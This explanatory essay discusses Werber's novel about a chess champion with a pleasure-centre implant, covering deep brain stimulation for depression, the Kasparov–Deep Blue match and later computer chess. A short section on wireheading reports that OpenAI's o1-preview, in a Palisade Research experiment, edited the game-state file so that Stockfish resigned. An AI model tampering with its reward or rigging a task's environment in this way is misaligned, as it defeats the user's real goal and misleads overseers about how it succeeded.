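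Some doctors have predicted a device of roughly this kind. BioEdge reported that the neurosurgeon Tipu Aziz told the London *Times* there was evidence an implantable "sex chip" would work, though the existing wiring was "intrusive and crude". Aziz thought that remote control might be possible within ten years and that users might switch the chip on and off when they needed it. BioEdge worried about brainwashing, manipulative marketing and addiction. The first two require someone other than the user to influence the switch, so those risks depend on who has access to it.

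### When doctors set the current

Surgeons already put electrodes in or near the medial forebrain bundle as an experimental treatment for severe depression that nothing else has helped. In 2013 Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues reported on seven such patients in Germany. Six improved substantially, most of them within days, and four of those recovered almost completely. When the surgeons tested the current during the operation, the patients became noticeably more interested in their surroundings, which looks more like a return of wanting than like intense pleasure.

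A later trial, which Volker Coenen and colleagues published in 2019, had sixteen patients and a better design, in which some patients spent the first two months with the stimulator off without knowing it. The average score on a standard depression scale was 29.6 before surgery and 12.9 over a year of stimulation. All sixteen met the trial's definition of a response at some point, ten within a week, and half were in remission after a year. The most common side effect was a temporary squint, because the nerves that move the eyes run close by.

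These are impressive figures for patients whom other treatments had not helped, but the comparison with an inactive stimulator is less clear. Both groups improved after the operation, before the inactive group had received current. Coenen and colleagues attributed this to the small injury from inserting the electrode, and found a further improvement once the current was switched on. Expectation may also have contributed. Sixteen patients are too few to say exactly how much the stimulation added.

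Stimulation can cause euphoria, though that isn't the aim. Coenen's group had become interested in the medial forebrain bundle partly because of a man with Parkinson's disease who became abnormally elated when current from a nearby electrode spread into it. The elation went away when the doctors changed the settings. Normally, doctors set the current, and patients can adjust it only within limits the doctors choose, if at all. Fincher, by contrast, would have had a partner with an interest in his results and no medical duty to him.

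A German patient's request put his doctors in an awkward position. He had severe anxiety and obsessive–compulsive disorder, and his electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens, one of the places where the bundle's dopamine fibres end. As his doctors raised the voltage he grew happier, until the feeling overwhelmed him, and they settled on a lower setting that relieved his symptoms. The next day he asked for a little more, to feel happier still, and they refused. Matthis Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discussed the case in their 2012 article *How happy is too happy?* The refusal protected him from the first danger, but it also meant that his doctors were deciding how happy he should be.

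### Wireheading in AI

Researchers borrowed the word wireheading for a related problem in artificial intelligence. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number as its reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high numbers. The designers want the number to track success at some task. If the program can reach the sensor or the code that produces the number, however, it may be able to set the number to its maximum and ignore the task. Like Olds's rats, it would get the reward without the thing that normally earns it, although it need not feel pleasure for this to happen. This differs from exploiting a flawed score, where the program leaves the reward mechanism alone and finds behaviour that the designers' measure wrongly counts as success.

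Michael Crichton's novel *The Terminal Man* (1972) contains a human version of the flawed score. Surgeons implant forty electrodes in a man's brain to control his seizures, but the current also stimulates his pleasure centre. Because the device rewards seizures, his brain begins to produce more of them, even though he never takes over the switch.

In a 2025 experiment, Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told language models to win against Stockfish, a very strong chess engine, and gave them access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes edited the file that recorded the position, so that the engine was in a losing position and resigned. It tried to cheat in 37% of its games and won by cheating in 6%. When it won this way, it met the literal instruction to win but defeated its purpose. It had not seized a reward signal,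 because it wasn't being trained during the games and received no reward. Anyone who rewarded Fincher with pulses for winning would run the risk that he too would cheat, unless they also checked how he had won.

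## The chess champion against the computer

The audience in Cannes believes that Fincher, without help, has taken the world chess title back from a machine. Nobody in the hall knows that his will to win has an artificial source.

A computer may have contributed to Fincher's victory. The publisher's text in SIDE credits the discovery of the Ultimate Secret to a human brain "aidé d'un ordinateur" (aided by a computer), and the genius in the story shares his mind with an AI. If this genius is Fincher's partner, then two humans and a computer beat another computer, though the crowd applauded the win as humanity's. The French phrase gives the computer only a supporting role, but sharing a mind is a closer arrangement, in which it could become hard to tell who had an idea first.

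### Does wanting to win make a player stronger?

Fincher's argument in his victory speech depends on a claim he never defends, that the best human chess is stronger than the best computer chess. He says that a computer always plays at full strength because nothing discourages it, while a human has a reason to win. But a reason to win can only make Fincher use more of the ability he already has, so he will beat a computer that always plays its best only if his own best is better.

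Werber's account of the deciding game makes the gap easy to miss. Fincher compares the position with games he has won and lost, runs through the possible moves and considers the likely replies. Deep Blue IV does much the same, using the millions of endgames in its memory. Because the two seem to play by the same method, the desire to win looks like the only difference between them.

Motivation probably matters more in the years before a match than during it. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalled that his answers disappointed journalists who kept asking for the secret of his success. He ate nothing special, and he worked hard because his mother had taught him to. But he also considered the ability to work for days without losing focus a talent in itself. A current would not help Fincher much to find a checkmate with seconds left on the clock, but if it made him study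 chess every evening, it would help to explain how he started late and became a master so quickly.

A win by a stimulated player is weak evidence of what ordinary human ambition can do. It might show that extra motivation improves play, but one game with a fly on the board is poor evidence even for that. A proper test would compare many games by the same player with and without brain stimulation.

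### What happened in New York

The real match took place in Manhattan from 3 to 11 May 1997. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue the year before, and most experts expected him to win again. The winner's prize was $700,000. The computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat described the rematch game by game in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. Kasparov won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the sixth in 19 moves, so Deep Blue won by 3½ points to 2½.

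Deep Blue had 512 specialised chess chips and examined roughly 200 million positions a second. Like other chess engines of the time, it searched a tree of possible moves and replies. It scored the position at the end of each branch, based on the pieces and their placing, then worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose its best move. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin had worked full-time since August 1996 on testing the machine and improving its chess knowledge.

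The second game showed both the strength and the limits of this method. In one position, Deep Blue first chose a queen move that won material, but the move's score fell as the search went deeper, because Kasparov would get good play in return. The program spent about fifteen minutes on the position instead of the usual three, and settled on a quiet bishop move that kept its gains without giving him that chance. Kasparov thought only the world's top players could have found it. Later, Deep Blue made a serious error that would have let him force a draw by checking its king endlessly. The draw was a few moves too deep for the search. Kasparov missed it too and resigned, partly because he assumed that such a strong machine would not have allowed it.

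Kasparov could not understand how the same player could find the bishop move and miss the draw, and he suggested that humans had chosen some of Deep Blue's moves. IBM denied it, and Schaeffer and Plaat thought the computer's search adequately explained both moves. In Werber's novel, the human player has hidden help, and nobody suspects it.

Kasparov's collapse fits the first half of Fincher's speech much better than the second. Kasparov lost heart, which Deep Blue could not have done. In *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ*, Bruce Weber (1997) reported for *The New York Times* that Kasparov said he had lost his "fighting spirit" and had felt the match was over before the final game began. Asked why, Kasparov said that he was a human being and was afraid when he saw something well beyond his understanding.

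Kasparov had a reason to win. His adviser Michael Khodarkovsky called his opening in the last game a gamble and explained that Kasparov had not come to play for a draw, which would have tied the match. If Khodarkovsky was right, wanting to win made Kasparov play worse, but Schaeffer and Plaat thought it more likely that he had played two familiar moves in the wrong order.

Deep Blue's builders badly wanted it to win, though the machine itself had no motives. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who led the work on its chips, started the project in 1985 and needed twelve years to beat the champion, according to his preface in the French edition from Le jardin des Livres (2022). Fincher's contrast between a motivated human and an indifferent computer leaves these people out.

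Kasparov's view of the result changed. A week after the match, he found "a very human sense of danger" in Deep Blue's second game and thought it might mark a revolution in computer science. In his 2010 essay, he called the victory a human achievement by the IBM team and compared the machine's intelligence to that of a programmable alarm clock, though he added that losing to a $10 million alarm clock had not made him feel any better. He also denied that skill at chess is a sign of general intelligence. Fincher calls the defeat a disgrace for all humanity, which gives it more significance than Kasparov eventually did.

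### How long could a human still win?

Werber changed what happened after Kasparov lost to Deep Blue. In the novel, computers hold the official world title, while the real Kasparov kept his. In reality, IBM also shut the project down soon after the match, so Kasparov never got the rematch he wanted, and there was no Deep Blue III or IV.

But a human victory was a reasonable thing to imagine in 2001. On the day Kasparov lost, the former US champion Lev Alburt offered to bet $10,000 that Boris Gulko, a grandmaster outside the world's top fifty, would beat Deep Blue. The results of the main matches before and after the novel show how close the contest was:

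| Year | Human player | Computer | Score (human first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Blue | 4–2 |
| 1997 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Blue | 2½–3½ |
| 2002 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4–4 |
| 2003 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Junior | 3–3 |
| 2003 | Garry Kasparov | X3D Fritz | 2–2 |
| 2006 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 2–4 |

Kramnik, who had taken the world title from Kasparov in 2000, played the first of his two matches in Bahrain, less than a year after the novel came out. In *Deep Fritz et Vladimir Kramnik ex-aequo*, a report on the French site LinuxFr, scylla (2002) noted that Kramnik kept to his usual style, whereas Kasparov had tried to be unpredictable and had hurt himself more than his opponent. Kramnik took an early lead but lost it in the middle of the match. Four years later, in Bonn, he overlooked a checkmate in one move and lost the match without winning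 a game.

Kasparov said that humans and computers could compete seriously only from 1994 to 2004, because computers were too weak before then and too strong afterwards. Werber therefore published his story while its premise was still plausible, though it would remain so for only a few more years.

In his 2010 essay Kasparov also complained that programmers had given up on making a computer learn chess as a person does, because searching through millions of positions already worked. Machines that learned came sooner than he seems to have expected. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul while tens of millions of people watched online (Taylor, 2016, *The Concept of 'Cat Face'*). Its successor AlphaZero, presented in 2017, started with only the rules of chess and improved by playing against itself. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then one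 of the strongest engines, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six. It searched about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million, because it was much better at selecting which moves to examine.

AlphaZero has since been superseded too. Stockfish began using a neural network to evaluate positions in 2020, and in 2025 and 2026 it plays far better than any human, even on an ordinary laptop. The best engines are rated above 3,600 points, while the human record, set by Magnus Carlsen, is 2,882. The ratings aren't strictly comparable, because engines earn theirs against one another, but handicap games also show a large gap. Leela Chess Zero, which is built on AlphaZero's method, has started fast games against grandmasters without one of its knights and still won many of them. Motivation could not close a gap of this size, so Fincher would lose today with or without his implant.

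Fincher also fears that people will stop trying to surpass themselves. The Go champion Lee Sedol retired in 2019 and said that even as the best human player he would face an entity that nobody could defeat, which is close to what Fincher feared. But many more people went on playing. Kasparov recalled predictions that the public would lose interest in chess after 1997, and they proved wrong. Chess engines gave children in countries with few coaches a strong opponent at home, and teenagers became grandmasters at younger ages than before.

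### Humans and computers on the same side

In 1998, three years before the novel appeared, Kasparov tested something like the brain "aidé d'un ordinateur" (aided by a computer) that the publisher describes. He played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov at León in Spain, and each had a computer beside him during the games, a format Kasparov called Advanced Chess. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but the match with computers ended 3–3. Kasparov concluded that the computers had removed his advantage in calculating tactics, since neither player had to worry about blunders.

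In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, which allowed any combination of people and machines. A strong player with a fairly weak laptop could beat Hydra, a chess supercomputer of the same type as Deep Blue. Several grandmasters entered with powerful equipment, but two American amateurs using three computers won. Kasparov credited their skill in directing the machines to analyse particular positions deeply, and argued that a good method of working with the computers had counted for more than chess talent or computing power.

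That result became a popular argument that humans with computers would always outperform computers alone, but the argument has not held up in chess. In international correspondence chess, players can consult engines and have days for each move, and nearly all games at the top now end in draws. A player can still choose the opening or decide which lines the engine examines for longer, but this rarely beats an opponent with the same software. The novel's partnership is therefore most believable if the human contributes something the computer cannot do well, such as deciding what is worth looking for.

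### What Werber has said about AI

Werber himself has been more relaxed about computers than his champion. He told journalists in Seoul on 28 June 2023 that AI would improve books, because it would push writers towards more original stories "that can outthink technology". Lee Jian (2023) also reports in *Bernard Werber basks in Korean audience's love* that Werber thought humanity should embrace technology and not fear it.

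Chess offers some support for this prediction. Kasparov wrote in 2010 that players who trained with engines were becoming almost as free of dogma as the machines, and cared less whether a move looked right than whether it worked. But he also thought people were starting to play more like computers, which is not really the originality Werber had in mind. Novelists also have no equivalent of the chess player's test, which is to play an unusual move and see whether it works.

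Werber told readers in Guangzhou on 12 July 2026 that he sometimes used AI to gather documents or structure his plots. According to Xinhua's *L'écrivain français Bernard Werber rencontre ses lecteurs chinois à Guangzhou* (2026), he called it a good assistant but said that the heart of a story and its emotional weight must come from the writer's own life.

This is close to the publisher's 2001 phrase, with a human mind in charge and a computer helping. In the 2023 remark, Werber expects a strong machine to make people try harder, as Fincher does in his speech. But Fincher wants revenge on the computer, while Werber gives it part of his research. The novel's ending fits less well with Werber's advice to embrace technology, because the two journalists defeat the genius who works with an AI. Werber may have changed his mind in the two decades between the book and these remarks, or he may have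 wanted a good villain.

Werber has also given his own answer to the novel's opening question, what makes us act. At the Seoul International Book Fair in June 2026, he contrasted a life spent on work, money and family with one that begins by asking why we were born and what only we can contribute. According to The Korea Times' *French author urges Korean readers to follow inner calling over material success* (2026), he believes happiness comes from discovering the talent that each person is born to develop. Electrical stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle could make somebody pursue such a talent harder, but it could not help them identify it.
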